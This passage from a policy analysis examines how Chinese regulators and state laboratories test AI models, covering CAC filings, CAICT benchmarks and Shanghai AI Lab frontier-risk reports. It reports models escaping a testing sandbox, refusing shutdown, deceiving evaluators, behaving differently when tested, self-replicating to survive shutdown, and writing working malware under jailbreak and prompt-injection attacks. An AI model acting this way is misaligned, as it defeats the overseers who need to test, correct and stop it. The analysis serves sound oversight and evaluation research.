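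Suppose the company then substitutes a model that is far better at programming and can break into computer networks. The new model could produce the same figures, because the tests don't require a model to fix software, find a security flaw or plan an experiment. The public version of Kimi K3.1 Pro and the unrestricted version, which is better at hacking, could also both score 94% on these tests, and an official comparing the two filings would see no difference.

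A higher content score doesn't mean a stronger model either. In 2024, a laboratory at Fudan University gave ByteDance's chatbot a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 7.1%, The Decoder reported. GPT-4o was one of the most capable models in the world at the time.

The CAC could learn much more with the access it already has. An official with an unfiltered account and an API connection could run a standard coding or cyber test, provided the company didn't cap the account's usage. No public evidence shows that the CAC does this.

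### What Beijing is adding

The additions so far include binding orders, advice and plans. The CAC can make a company change its product, as it did with MiniMax's safeguards against malicious code. Such safeguards make the model decline requests, so checking them is still close to content testing.

Measures issued in 2025 also require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* adds that Z.ai has taken down its public list of software flaws found by GLM-5.3 and says future findings will go into state vulnerability databases instead. Officials would get some idea of what the model can do from those entries, but they would see only the flaws that Z.ai reported, not how many attempts each one took or what the model missed.

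The AI Safety Governance Framework is much broader, but companies don't have to follow it. TC260 published the first edition in 2024. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the second, from September 2025, as non-binding guidance. The second edition added the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, gave more attention to open-weight models and the loss of human control, and recommended "establishing an AI safety assessment system".

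That second edition grades risks by three factors, including the system's level of intelligence. Anyone who applies the grading seriously must therefore measure the system's capability or rely on the developer's claims about it. Ten days after publishing the framework, TC260 invited organisations to help turn the grading into a formal standard. Sheehan and Singer expect China to convert this kind of guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. They also judge that China lags behind the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

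The third edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 14 September 2026. TC260 produced it under the CAC's guidance with help from research institutes, companies and the CAC's own data and technology support centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The CAC therefore has at least one technical unit, though Xinhua's announcement doesn't mention it testing models. OhmyNews reports that the new edition treats AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) and robots as separate categories of risk, and sorts risks into five levels. It also discusses real cases in which models deceived their evaluators or refused to shut down. The drafters therefore know that a model can behave differently during testing, but the content standard, which uses fixed banks of questions, doesn't check for this.

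The CAC, the NDRC and MIIT also issued a policy on agents in May 2026. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, developers must get better at spotting improper behaviour by an agent, stepping in, blocking it and recovering from it. The article calls the document both a policy and a set of rules, so it's hard to tell how binding it is. The requirements it describes concern controls and don't include a capability test. A mandatory national standard on agent safety would be clearer, but officials were still drafting it in September. That month Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that break out of their test environments and attack outside systems. To check for that, someone has to give the model tools and a realistic task and watch what it does, because a list of forbidden questions wouldn't reveal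 it.

The strongest signal came from the State Council, which called for better "systems and rules for science and technology ethics, testing, and certification" at a meeting chaired by Premier Li Qiang on 29 June 2026. Trivium China's *State Council signals AI safety testing regime* (2026) takes this to mean that Beijing is preparing to control which models can be released. That's a reasonable reading, but the State Council was instructing the government and put no new duty on developers.

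Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark for AI models by mid-July. In October, the Ministry of Commerce began requiring companies to register exports of certain AI technologies, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). This registration is separate from the CAC's filing.

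On 3 November, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said the commission was speeding up legislation on AI and would draw up safety standards covering models from development to use. Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI* reports that companies would get a transition period and sector-by-sector trial schemes. Standards that start at development could apply to a model long before its maker has anything to file, which would be a big change from the present system.

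As of early December 2026, these were still plans, and no published rule required Chinese developers to have their models' coding, cyber or research abilities tested before release. The CAC may be asking for such tests privately, which Sheehan's description of its informal contacts makes plausible, but nobody has documented it.

### American and British access

China can require more of developers than the United States or Britain can. A Chinese company that wants to open a chatbot to the public must first let officials try it, and they can delay its release until they are satisfied. CAISI tests American companies' models only because those companies agreed. UK AISI also relies on developers' cooperation and has no legal power to demand a model.

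Under the American executive order of June 2026, a company can still decline to give pre-release access of up to 30 days. The Guangzhou guide, by contrast, sets no time limit on the officials' review, and some Chinese companies have spent months in the process. Washington has other ways to apply pressure. Asia Society describes how the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. That order didn't give American testers a right to examine the company's next model.

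American agencies have weaker access to models than the CAC does, but they run more demanding capability evaluations. The classified tests under the June order are meant to show whether a model can find software vulnerabilities, write code to exploit them and damage critical infrastructure. Since April 2024, American nuclear officials and the national laboratories have also assessed Anthropic's models in a Top Secret environment for what they might reveal about nuclear and radiological weapons. The CAC could probably get the accounts to run similar evaluations without a new law, but it would still need skilled testers.

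Chinese models have already faced tougher tests abroad. In August, researchers said that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had escaped a UK AISI testing sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. K3 could have answered all 2,000 questions in a Chinese content bank correctly without anyone learning that it could escape a sandbox.

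## What CAICT tests

CAICT, MIIT's testing institute, measures the abilities of large models, which the CAC's filing procedure doesn't do. It has been comparing models with one another since 2024. Its leading role in the AI Industry Alliance probably gives it a lot of influence over the industry, according to *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, says CAICT has kept its safety tests going partly because the alliance gets companies to take part.

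CAICT has two main sets of tests. Fangsheng mostly measures what models can do, though it also checks their answers for gender bias, violence and offences against "public order and morality". The AI Safety Benchmark mostly measures how easily models produce something harmful or false.

### Fangsheng

Of CAICT's tests, Fangsheng (FactTesting in English) comes closest to ranking models by ability. By April 2025 it had completed six rounds and covered more than 200 open and closed models, according to Baidu Geek Talk, in *What Do the Latest AIIA FactTesting Benchmarks Reveal About China's Large Language Models?* (2025). That is roughly one round every two or three months. The plan for the rest of 2025 was to add tests of image and video generation and some early tests of agents.

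CAICT describes Fangsheng as having four parts: a set of abilities to measure, test methods, question sets and software tools. The description in CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告*, an industry report from January 2026, doesn't include the number of questions or how many tries each model gets. Artificial Analysis publishes both for its own index. CAICT has also published an international standard for benchmarking large models.

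CAICT says the overall ability of the leading language models rose 30% during 2025. It names GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4, Claude 4.5 and five Chinese models: DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen3, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.5. The 30% figure depends on which tests are included, so it doesn't mean the models became 30% more capable. The leading Chinese models matched the foreign ones on basic abilities but were clearly behind on reasoning, which CAICT considers one of the main causes of the overall gap. CAICT could have left this out if it only wanted to promote Chinese industry.

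Fangsheng also ranks individual developers. According to Baidu's technical blog, at an alliance meeting in Nanjing in April 2025, its Wenxin 4.5 came first for basic ability and its Wenxin X1 came first for reasoning. The blog doesn't give the scores or name the runners-up. Eight months later, CAICT named no Baidu models among the leaders, although its list ends with "and others". Without the scores, outsiders can't tell whether Baidu fell behind or the spring tests suited its models unusually well.

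CAICT probably chose the foreign models itself, since OpenAI and Google are unlikely to have registered for a Chinese industry ranking. It could do the same with any Chinese model that has a public API or published weights. It is less clear whether Chinese companies apply to enter Fangsheng or CAICT includes them without an application.

The industry report also lists weaknesses in benchmark testing worldwide, and there is no reason to think Fangsheng avoids them. Most tests still work like school exams, and research on testing models in live, changing environments has only just begun. Methods for detecting whether a model has already seen the questions are immature. Some developers cheat by renaming someone else's model, and testers can still catch them only if the original has a watermark. AI models are biased when they grade other models' answers, so grading open-ended work takes a lot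 of expensive expert time.

CAICT wants regular benchmark results, such as measurements of the gap between Chinese and foreign models, to become a "data foundation" for national decisions, including industrial policy. It also lists supporting regulators as a use of benchmarks. So at least one state institute wants roughly the job that no Chinese body formally has. But CAICT gives no example of a ministry changing a decision because of a Fangsheng score.

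### The AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT launched the AI Safety Benchmark with the alliance in April 2024. More than 30 companies, research institutes and universities have helped build it. It has over a million test items and more than 80 attack templates, which are reusable ways of wording a request to get past a model's refusals. The items mainly cover legal and political red lines, social ethics, and data security.

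In mid-2025, CAICT was releasing new results every quarter, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. The first round covered some unusual topics, such as whether a model showed an "appeal for power" or an "inclination for anti-humanity". For the last quarter of 2024, CAICT attacked seven language models and nine models that also handle images, using methods such as prompt injection, which inserts hostile instructions into the model's input. The next round reported only on hallucination, meaning false or unsupported statements. Ding took this as a sign that the benchmark was shrinking, but corrected himself after finding detailed tests of coding models that he had missed.

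CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, describes a hallucination test in which the tester compares the model's statements with authoritative sources. The tester also checks whether the answer contradicts what the user said or misses the point of the question. CAICT found hallucination rates above 10% in language models and above 30% in multimodal models. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* adds that all 15 models in the published comparison exceeded 10%, though their rates varied widely. These rates partly reflect ability, but a model can also lower its rate by declining to answer hard questions.

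Other tests are closer to the CAC's content testing. CAICT and Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, examined the reasoning that DeepSeek R1 writes out before its answer, and found sensitive material in 6% of cases. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when testers tried to elicit it. An official could use either result to demand better filters, but neither shows how well the model reasons.

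CAICT itself noted this difference in a November 2025 safety report, which said that Chinese and foreign safety tests use similar methods but look for different things. Foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, and Chinese ones on compliance with the country's laws, policies and values, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the research organisation Concordia AI. The same split appears in the governance report, where the example of content testing is the alliance's own benchmark, but the examples of testing for dangerous levels of ability are all American: the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, and METR, which has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release.

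The November report ranks loss of control over very advanced AI as a "medium-low" priority because CAICT thinks it is unlikely soon, though it would be extremely serious. The report gives much more attention to cyberattacks. It doesn't discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear misuse, which surprised Concordia because CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, had publicly stressed those dangers.

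### The test of 15 coding models

The most relevant evidence is CAICT's 2025 assessment of 15 open-source coding models. Nine were Alibaba's Qwen models, four were Z.ai's GLM models and two came from DeepSeek. CAICT announced the ratings in July and published the full assessment in November.

The benchmark's coding set has more than 15,000 items, covering nine programming languages, 14 kinds of programming work and 13 attack methods. CAICT built it by taking code from real open-source projects, turning it into risky examples, and using attack methods to write malicious instructions. CAICT doesn't say that all 15 models answered every item.

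CAICT tested the models on three kinds of task: writing code from a description, rewriting existing code, and explaining code in words. It looked for ordinary failures, such as faulty or invented code, and checked whether the models would help with malware.

The first task produced the worst results. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced attack prompts, the models refused less than 40% of the time. They resisted 53.7% of requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose. The models also made mistakes when explaining code, but CAICT thought attackers would gain less from that.

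CAICT rated the risk as "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two. It judged the group medium risk overall and warned that coding models could enable autonomous cyberattacks on a wide scale.

These figures help in judging safeguards, but like content tests they don't separate a model's willingness to write an attack from its ability to write one. A skilled model that refuses nearly every request and a weak one whose code doesn't run could both score well. Because these were open models, CAICT could have removed their tendency to refuse before testing them, but the published accounts don't mention this.

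The 9.5% figure is the exception, because a model needs some ability to produce an attack that works unaltered. It is still only a minimum, since a model that refuses might have been able to write a working attack. As described, the tasks also cover only writing, changing and explaining code, not the longer work of finding an unknown flaw and using it to get through a defended network.

CAICT published most of the results without saying which model each belonged to. DeepSeek could have made both of the high-risk models or neither. An official with only the published report couldn't compare the three companies.

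### The 2026 round and a second benchmark

CAICT invited Chinese companies to register for its first assessments of 2026. Testing was due in June and July, after which CAICT would issue certificates and publicise the results. ChinAI doesn't mention a fee, so it's unclear whether MIIT or the companies pay for the tests.

The programme's five categories go well beyond models. They include the safety of coding models, the trustworthiness of platforms for building models, the security of AI smartphones, and automated tests of agents. Another test measures the "AI coding autonomy rate". If that means how much programming an AI does without human help, it could be a real measure of ability, but the announcement gave few details.

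Companies decide whether to enter, so a firm with an exceptional model can stay out. A voluntary round may therefore be a poor way to find out which company is ahead, though it may work well as a certification scheme.

Companies also tend to use certificates as advertising. In a separate CAICT programme launched in January 2025, SenseTime's SenseNova received Level 4+, the highest grade for multimodal models. SenseTime announced in *A First in China* that no other model in the country had achieved it. Once a second model earns the same grade, the certificate can't show which is better.

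The safety benchmark that the authorities were building in July 2026 is separate from CAICT's. Chen reports that the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, another body under MIIT, was recruiting companies and experts to help create it. Chen doesn't mention CAICT, and no public evidence connects CAICT to the project. The centre said existing frameworks didn't meet the needs of complex safety governance, a criticism that presumably applies to CAICT's benchmark.

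The new benchmark will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will stress-test models and give them many automatically generated inputs, with people overseeing the process. Chen says it will test for 31 risks in five categories. The CAC's filing standard also has 31 risks in five categories, so this is very likely the same list. If it is, the benchmark will make compliance easier to check but won't add a measure of coding, hacking or scientific ability.

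### How independent the tests are

CAICT works closely with the companies it tests. It shares the copyright of *大模型安全研究报告*, a 2024 report on large-model safety, with Alibaba Cloud, and Alibaba made nine of the 15 coding models. The governance report thanks Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu for their help. CAICT also drafted the alliance's safety commitments, which 22 companies have signed.

None of this shows that a company influenced a score. Eleven of the 15 coding models were rated medium or high risk, which their makers would not have chosen. But the poor results were mostly anonymous, so no company had to account for them publicly, while Baidu's first place and SenseTime's top grade became public under the companies' names. CAICT may need to keep poor results anonymous so that firms continue to take part.

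The table applies the four tests of independence to each programme.

| Programme | Who chooses the tests? | Who runs them? | Whose models and computers? | Can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fangsheng | CAICT and the alliance | Apparently CAICT | Closed models need the developer's servers; open ones don't | Partly: some rankings name companies |
| AI Safety Benchmark | CAICT, with over 30 partners, including companies | CAICT, at least once jointly with a company | Same as Fangsheng | Hardly: CAICT usually withholds names |
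| 2025 coding assessment | CAICT, using the same benchmark | CAICT | Open-source models, so the developers needn't be involved | Hardly: most results are anonymous |
| 2026 round | CAICT sets the tests; companies decide whether to enter | CAICT | Unclear | CAICT promised to publicise results |
| July 2026 benchmark | The research centre and the companies it recruits | Unclear | Unclear | Too early to say |

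The coding assessment is strongest on access, because CAICT could have run it without the developers' permission. Fangsheng is better at naming the top-performing models. Both are hard to compare with other testers' work. CAICT's governance report says that safety testing still has no authoritative, unified system and that different institutions' results are hard to compare.

### Whether CAICT could rank the strongest models

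CAICT tests models' abilities as well as their safety. Its AI Safety Benchmark checks compliance and known weaknesses and shows little about ability, and the same is probably true of the July project. But CAICT has tested models regularly for more than two years, and it has already used Fangsheng to compare Chinese and foreign models, finding a specific weakness in the Chinese ones.

Its staff also know the foreign research. The governance report discusses work by Apollo Research on disguising a dangerous test as a routine task, and a study of models that behave more safely when they recognise an evaluation. Its four authors came from CAICT, the alliance, MIIT and the police ministry, according to ChinAI, so people in at least two ministries have seen this material. Running such evaluations is much harder than reading about them, though, and CAICT hasn't published results from one.

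CAICT can get the same open-weight model from many suppliers without asking its developer. During 2025, for example, it monitored DeepSeek R1 on 11 commercial platforms, only one of them DeepSeek's own. It was testing the hosting services rather than the model, and found that the average rate of successful requests rose from 87.01% in February to 99.36% in September.

CAICT has also tested R1 on Chinese-made chips and found that some of them gave roughly the same accuracy as a foreign system. For the foreign system, it used the figures in DeepSeek's own technical report, which came from Nvidia H800 chips. That was reasonable for a test of chips, but in a test of DeepSeek's model it would have meant relying on the developer's own results.

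CAICT seems to have most of what it needs to rank released models: a broad set of tests, foreign models for comparison, and access to open weights. Outsiders cannot judge how hard CAICT tries to get the best performance from each model, because the published accounts of Fangsheng contain little about tools, computing time or margins of error. These factors could easily hide small differences between the top Chinese firms. A large lead in a released model should still be visible, at least if it affects the abilities that Fangsheng measures.

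CAICT also uses outside scores. Its industry report cites Artificial Analysis to show how well Chinese open-source models perform against those from the rest of the world, and calls the user-voted results of LMArena (now Arena) an extremely useful reference.

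## CnAISDA and the state-backed laboratories

CAICT is also one of the eight founding members of CnAISDA, which presents itself abroad as China's version of the American and British AI safety institutes. Unlike those institutes, CnAISDA leaves testing to its members. Among them, the Shanghai AI Laboratory comes closest to foreign frontier testing in its public work, having published two long reports on dangerous abilities in Chinese and foreign models.

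### Why CnAISDA is a network

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023. A year later, an international network of ten members held its first meeting without China. This seems to have been at least partly because China had no official institute, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025).

Several groups appeared to be bidding to become China's AI safety institute during 2024, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper based on dozens of interviews. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites claimed to represent a Chinese institute before the government had announced one.

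A network let the government support several of these groups without choosing one over the others. The members kept their own staff and programmes, and the leadership could still decide later who should oversee frontier AI. Canada, France and India had already divided the work among existing bodies in the same way. The arrangement also put no new requirements on Chinese developers when Beijing mainly wanted AI to drive economic growth.

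When the party leadership called for an "AI safety supervision system" in July 2024, many observers expected an institute that would test frontier models in China, AI Frontiers recounts. CnAISDA, which launched in Paris in February 2025 alongside an international AI summit, has instead mainly represented China in talks abroad. Its launch document proposes early warning thresholds for catastrophic risks and says the world should keep "abreast of the potentially most advanced AI systems". Someone would have to measure those systems, but the proposals don't assign that work to any Chinese body.

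CnAISDA's founding members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), CAICT, and the China Center for Information Industry Development. No AI company is among them. The China Center for Information Industry Development is a surprising choice because it is an industrial development body under MIIT with little connection to AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may provide administrative support or represent industry among so many safety researchers.

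The network is centred on Tsinghua and uses the university's address and phone number. Its best-known figures there are Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award in computer science, and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who also works at Tsinghua, has been its main public spokesperson.

### Backing, staff and money

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues said only that the NDRC was possibly the department behind CnAISDA. Later that year AI Frontiers reported that an NDRC official had publicly confirmed the government's backing. This fits what Sheehan heard, that CnAISDA comes under the NDRC, though the official could have confirmed government support even if the NDRC were not in charge.

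The backing doesn't seem to have included much money. UK AISI started with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own in June 2025, and AI Frontiers gave the same description after the summer. CnAISDA's website was only in English.

This is why the Carnegie researchers concluded in June 2025 that CnAISDA wasn't set up to test frontier models independently. Later accounts give little reason to think this has changed. In mid-2026 neither Asia Society nor Sheehan described it as doing the work of CAISI or UK AISI. Neither was auditing its staff, so they could have missed a small team. But the main testing and standards projects that Beijing announced in the second half of 2026 went instead to TC260, the NDRC itself and a research centre under MIIT.

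CnAISDA also has limited influence over the companies. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2025, it presented a slightly expanded version of the safety commitments that CAICT's alliance had drafted. DeepSeek had signed the original but did not sign this version. CnAISDA is a network that relies on goodwill, so it can do little when a company declines to sign, and it would have the same problem if it asked to see an unreleased model.

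### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's first report

Shanghai AI Lab has done much more than the network it belongs to. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models available by 10 July 2025. Eight were Chinese (six from Alibaba and two from DeepSeek). The other ten came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral.

The testers assessed seven risks: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. They sorted the results for most of these into green, yellow and red zones. Green means a developer can release the model with routine monitoring, yellow means it should take stronger precautions, and red means it should stop developing or releasing the model until it has reduced the risk.

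No model reached the red zone. All stayed in the green zone for hacking and uncontrolled AI research, and most were in the yellow zone for persuasion. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models and said it needed more detailed work.

Before testing for dangers, the laboratory compared the models' general abilities on standard benchmarks in coding, reasoning, mathematics, knowledge, following instructions and using tools. It took some of the scores from a public leaderboard and ran the other tests itself. DeepSeek R1 beat Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B 50.3 to 26.1 on GAIA, a set of practical questions that require web browsing and other tools, but lost 83.8 to 90.8 on the programming test LiveCodeBench. An official could use these scores to compare the models, but not really the two companies, because R1 has about 20 times as many parameters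 as the largest Qwen-3 model tested.

The hacking tests show how much a ranking depends on the task. The first used CyBench, a set of 40 challenges from past hacking competitions in which the model must find a hidden piece of text on a computer system. Each model had one run per challenge, with up to 30 messages and three chances to submit an answer. R1 solved the most challenges, ten (25%), while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini each solved nine.

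The second test, PACEbench, used 15 scenarios that were more realistic than those in the first. The models had to exploit known flaws in real software, pick out vulnerable machines from a group, carry out an attack in several stages, or attack a defended target. They had up to five attempts at each, with a limit of 150 steps per task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 41.7 out of 100, o4-mini 38.3 and DeepSeek's R1 only 13.3. An official who saw only these results would have thought DeepSeek was far behind the Americans, though the first test suggested it had caught up.

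The laboratory also gave the models written quizzes on cybersecurity, and these were a poor guide to what the models could do. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored 91.1 on one quiz, SecBench, but Claude solved three times as many challenges as Qwen on CyBench.

Scores also depended on how the testers ran a model. Qwen-3-32B, which can either answer at once or reason step by step first, solved two of the 40 CyBench challenges with reasoning turned off and seven with it turned on. The limits of one run and 30 messages probably lowered scores as well, so the results are best read as a minimum for each model's ability.

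The testers ran most of the open-weight models on their own computers, using eight Nvidia A100 chips. They used an outside provider's API for DeepSeek's models and the largest Llama model, even though the weights were public, probably because these models were too large. Eight A100s have at most 640 gigabytes of memory in total, and R1's 685 billion parameters need more than that even at one byte each. The laboratory may well own more hardware than it used here, but the testers didn't themselves run R1, the most important model for judging China's progress at the time.

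### What the second report changed

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update by the same laboratory, replaced all the models with 13 new ones, which had to be available by the end of January 2026. Eight were Chinese, from six companies instead of two: Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Z.ai. Two of the eight, Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.8, were closed models. The update covered five of the original seven dangers, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical weapons.

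The laboratory was fairly quick. Its results came out seven weeks after 28 December 2025, the date in the name of the Doubao version it tested.

The biggest change to the hacking tests was to PACEbench, which grew from 15 tasks to 32. It now has 17 tasks with a single flaw on one machine (20% of the total score), seven with several machines (30%), five with linked attacks (30%) and three with defended targets (20%). Models again got five attempts at each task. Ten of the 13 models have published scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

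| Model | Developer | Single flaw | Several machines | Linked attacks | Defended targets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.133 | 0.000 | 0.190 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | ByteDance | 0.350 | 0.260 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.170 |
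| GLM-4.7 | Z.ai | 0.410 | 0.210 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.166 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0.470 | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.000 | 0.161 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | MiniMax | 0.350 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.333 | 0.153 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | ByteDance | 0.290 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.075 |
| Kimi K2 (0905) | Moonshot | 0.240 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.063 |
| Grok-4 | xAI | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.012 |

These totals can't be compared with the 2025 ones because the tasks and weights changed, so Claude's lower score doesn't mean Anthropic's models got worse at hacking.

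The table compares named models from competing Chinese firms on the same test, which is close to what a state would need to spot a leader. Two American models are well ahead, and four Chinese companies are bunched together behind them. Alibaba comes first among the Chinese firms, but it is effectively tied with ByteDance. Their scores differ only on the linked attacks, and by the smallest difference in that column.

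Moonshot's low score is misleading. The laboratory tested a September 2025 version of Kimi K2 without step-by-step reasoning, although Moonshot had released Kimi K2 Thinking before the January cut-off. Liu and colleagues report that reasoning models do better at these attacks. DeepSeek isn't in the table, and its V3.2 model appears only in a separate experiment with AI agents on a social network. An official therefore can't use this table to judge whether Moonshot or DeepSeek was ahead of Alibaba.

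The report also contradicts itself. The text says that no model succeeded against any defended target, but the table gives Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax 0.333 each, which would be one success out of three. Without those scores, MiniMax's total would fall from 0.153 to about 0.086, but the ranking would stay the same. The text also calls Seed-OSS the weakest model, although Kimi and Grok scored lower. Five pass-or-fail tasks can't produce a score of 0.067, so the testers must have given partial credit or used a rule they didn't describe. These problems don't change the broad picture, but an official would want them resolved before relying on the numbers.

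The other tests cover how models behave as well as what they can do. In one persuasion test, each model tried to change another AI model's opinion, and success rates ranged from 82.2% for Doubao to 98.8% for Claude and Gemini. In a second, each model tried to influence another model's vote. Doubao had the highest rate, 94.4%, and GPT-5.2 the lowest, 65.3%. Both tests used AI models as the audience, so they don't directly measure how well a model persuades people.

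To study deception, the researchers trained four open-weight models on data containing errors to see whether this would make them less honest in general. It did, even when faulty medical answers made up only 1% of the training examples. The dishonesty rate of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B rose by about 30 percentage points and that of Seed-OSS by about 24.

The main tests under the heading "uncontrolled AI research" examine whether AI agents pick up unsafe habits as they collect memories and tools. In one, agents handled 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance after seeing records of earlier "successful" work. GPT-5.2's rate of unsafe responses in customer service rose from zero to 100%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at zero in all four fields. These are useful safety results, but they don't show which model is better at doing the work of an AI researcher, which could be an important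 sign that one company is about to pull ahead.

The new self-replication test used the 2025 models again. An agent had to keep a service running while an automated process kept shutting down copies of it, and it passed if it set up a separate copy that survived. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this in 70% of runs with reasoning turned off, DeepSeek V3 in 50%, and no Qwen model in more than 10%. These models were old by February 2026, so the results provided little information about the current frontier.

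### The two Beijing institutes

BAAI is one of the main organisers of AI research in Beijing, and several Chinese experts first publicly welcomed the idea of a national safety institute at its June 2024 conference. It also tests models, and Singer and colleagues mention a joint project with Singapore in red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. In March 2025 the United States put BAAI on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying it with technology. That could make it harder for BAAI to work with American testers, though the list doesn't forbid non-commercial contact.

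The Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, or Beijing-AISI, works much like a national safety institute, but for the city of Beijing. It opened in September 2024 under Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng is one of CnAISDA's listed experts, but his institute isn't listed as a founding member. Singer and colleagues say Beijing-AISI appears to run safety-related evaluations of Chinese models. They also caution that the quality of evaluations by CnAISDA's members isn't always clear. Some of those evaluations test for dangerous abilities, such as giving advice on making hazardous chemicals, while others check for output that would embarrass the Chinese government.

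To help Beijing see who leads, either institute would need to publish comparisons of several firms' strongest models on difficult tasks, as the Shanghai laboratory has begun to do.

### How independent the laboratories are

The Shanghai laboratory is fairly independent of the companies. It chose the tests and ran them itself, and the 2026 report lists no company among its authors' affiliations. It also named the model behind nearly every score, which CAICT usually avoids doing. Outsiders can repeat some of the work because CyBench and many of the models are public, although public challenges may have ended up in the models' training data.

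The laboratory depends more on the companies for access, since closed models such as Doubao and Qwen3-Max run only on their developers' servers. It also relied on a foreign company, Google, for some of the marking. It used Gemini 2.5 Pro to identify which agents had behaved unsafely, and Gemini 3 Pro was one of the models under test. Liu and colleagues don't report that Google influenced the results, and Google probably didn't know about the tests.

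Both reports cover models that were available to the laboratory by the cut-off date. Neither describes a developer handing over an unreleased model or its training records.

Personal ties may matter more at CnAISDA than at the laboratory. Tsinghua helps start new companies, and Yao runs an undergraduate programme whose graduates have gone on to some of China's leading AI start-ups. When Yao advises the government on a model, he may therefore have taught the people who built it. He would then have a good idea of their abilities, but perhaps also a reason to assess them leniently.

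State backing should make the laboratories less financially dependent on the firms, but it doesn't make them independent of the government. DigiChina notes that all of CnAISDA's members are under state supervision. Such a laboratory might hesitate to publish a result that embarrassed Beijing, although the Shanghai laboratory did publish a table showing Chinese models well behind American ones.

Officials appear to have no duty to act on the laboratories' findings. The Shanghai laboratory's framework calls for pausing a model in the red zone, but the laboratory has no power to pause one. Its findings would have to reach the leadership through people such as Xue Lan or the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, who is an author of the 2026 report and one of CnAISDA's listed experts. Singer and colleagues think this group may already have influenced how Xi Jinping talks about AI risk, though that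 falls well short of a regulator holding back a model because of a test score.

### Whether building models makes a better judge

The Shanghai laboratory trains its own large models, the Intern series. That experience could address much of the complaint that the Chinese state lacks expertise, because people who have built a model know how training goes wrong, which settings matter and when a score is suspiciously high.

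The 2026 report offers some support for this. The researchers retrained a model with 235 billion parameters for their deception tests, which takes real engineering skill. They also trained two smaller Qwen models to resist persuasion, which by their own figures cut the average shift in the models' opinions by 62% and 49%. The same skill helps draw out a model's full ability.

But the laboratory has made little use of that skill to measure ability in its published tests. In the hacking tests, the team ran the models as their developers had released them, and nothing in the setup suggests that it tuned a model to find out how well it could do. The team also chose an older Kimi and left errors in the text, which suggests that it was short of time or staff rather than talent. Training models isn't the only way to get good at judging them, since UK AISI became a leading evaluator without building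 frontier models to compete with the companies it tests.

Because the laboratory builds its own models, it is also something of a competitor to other developers. Neither report includes the laboratory's Intern models, so readers can't see how they would have scored. A company like Moonshot might reasonably object to showing an unreleased model to people who are training their own, even if they work for the state. Beijing could order the company to cooperate. It could also send testers who don't build models, but it would then need to find people as good as the ones in Shanghai.

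## Testing by the security services and the PLA

China's intelligence service, police and armed forces don't compete with the developers, as the Shanghai laboratory does to some extent. They also employ many people to attack or defend computer networks. If Beijing wanted skilled testers with no product of their own, it might turn to them first.

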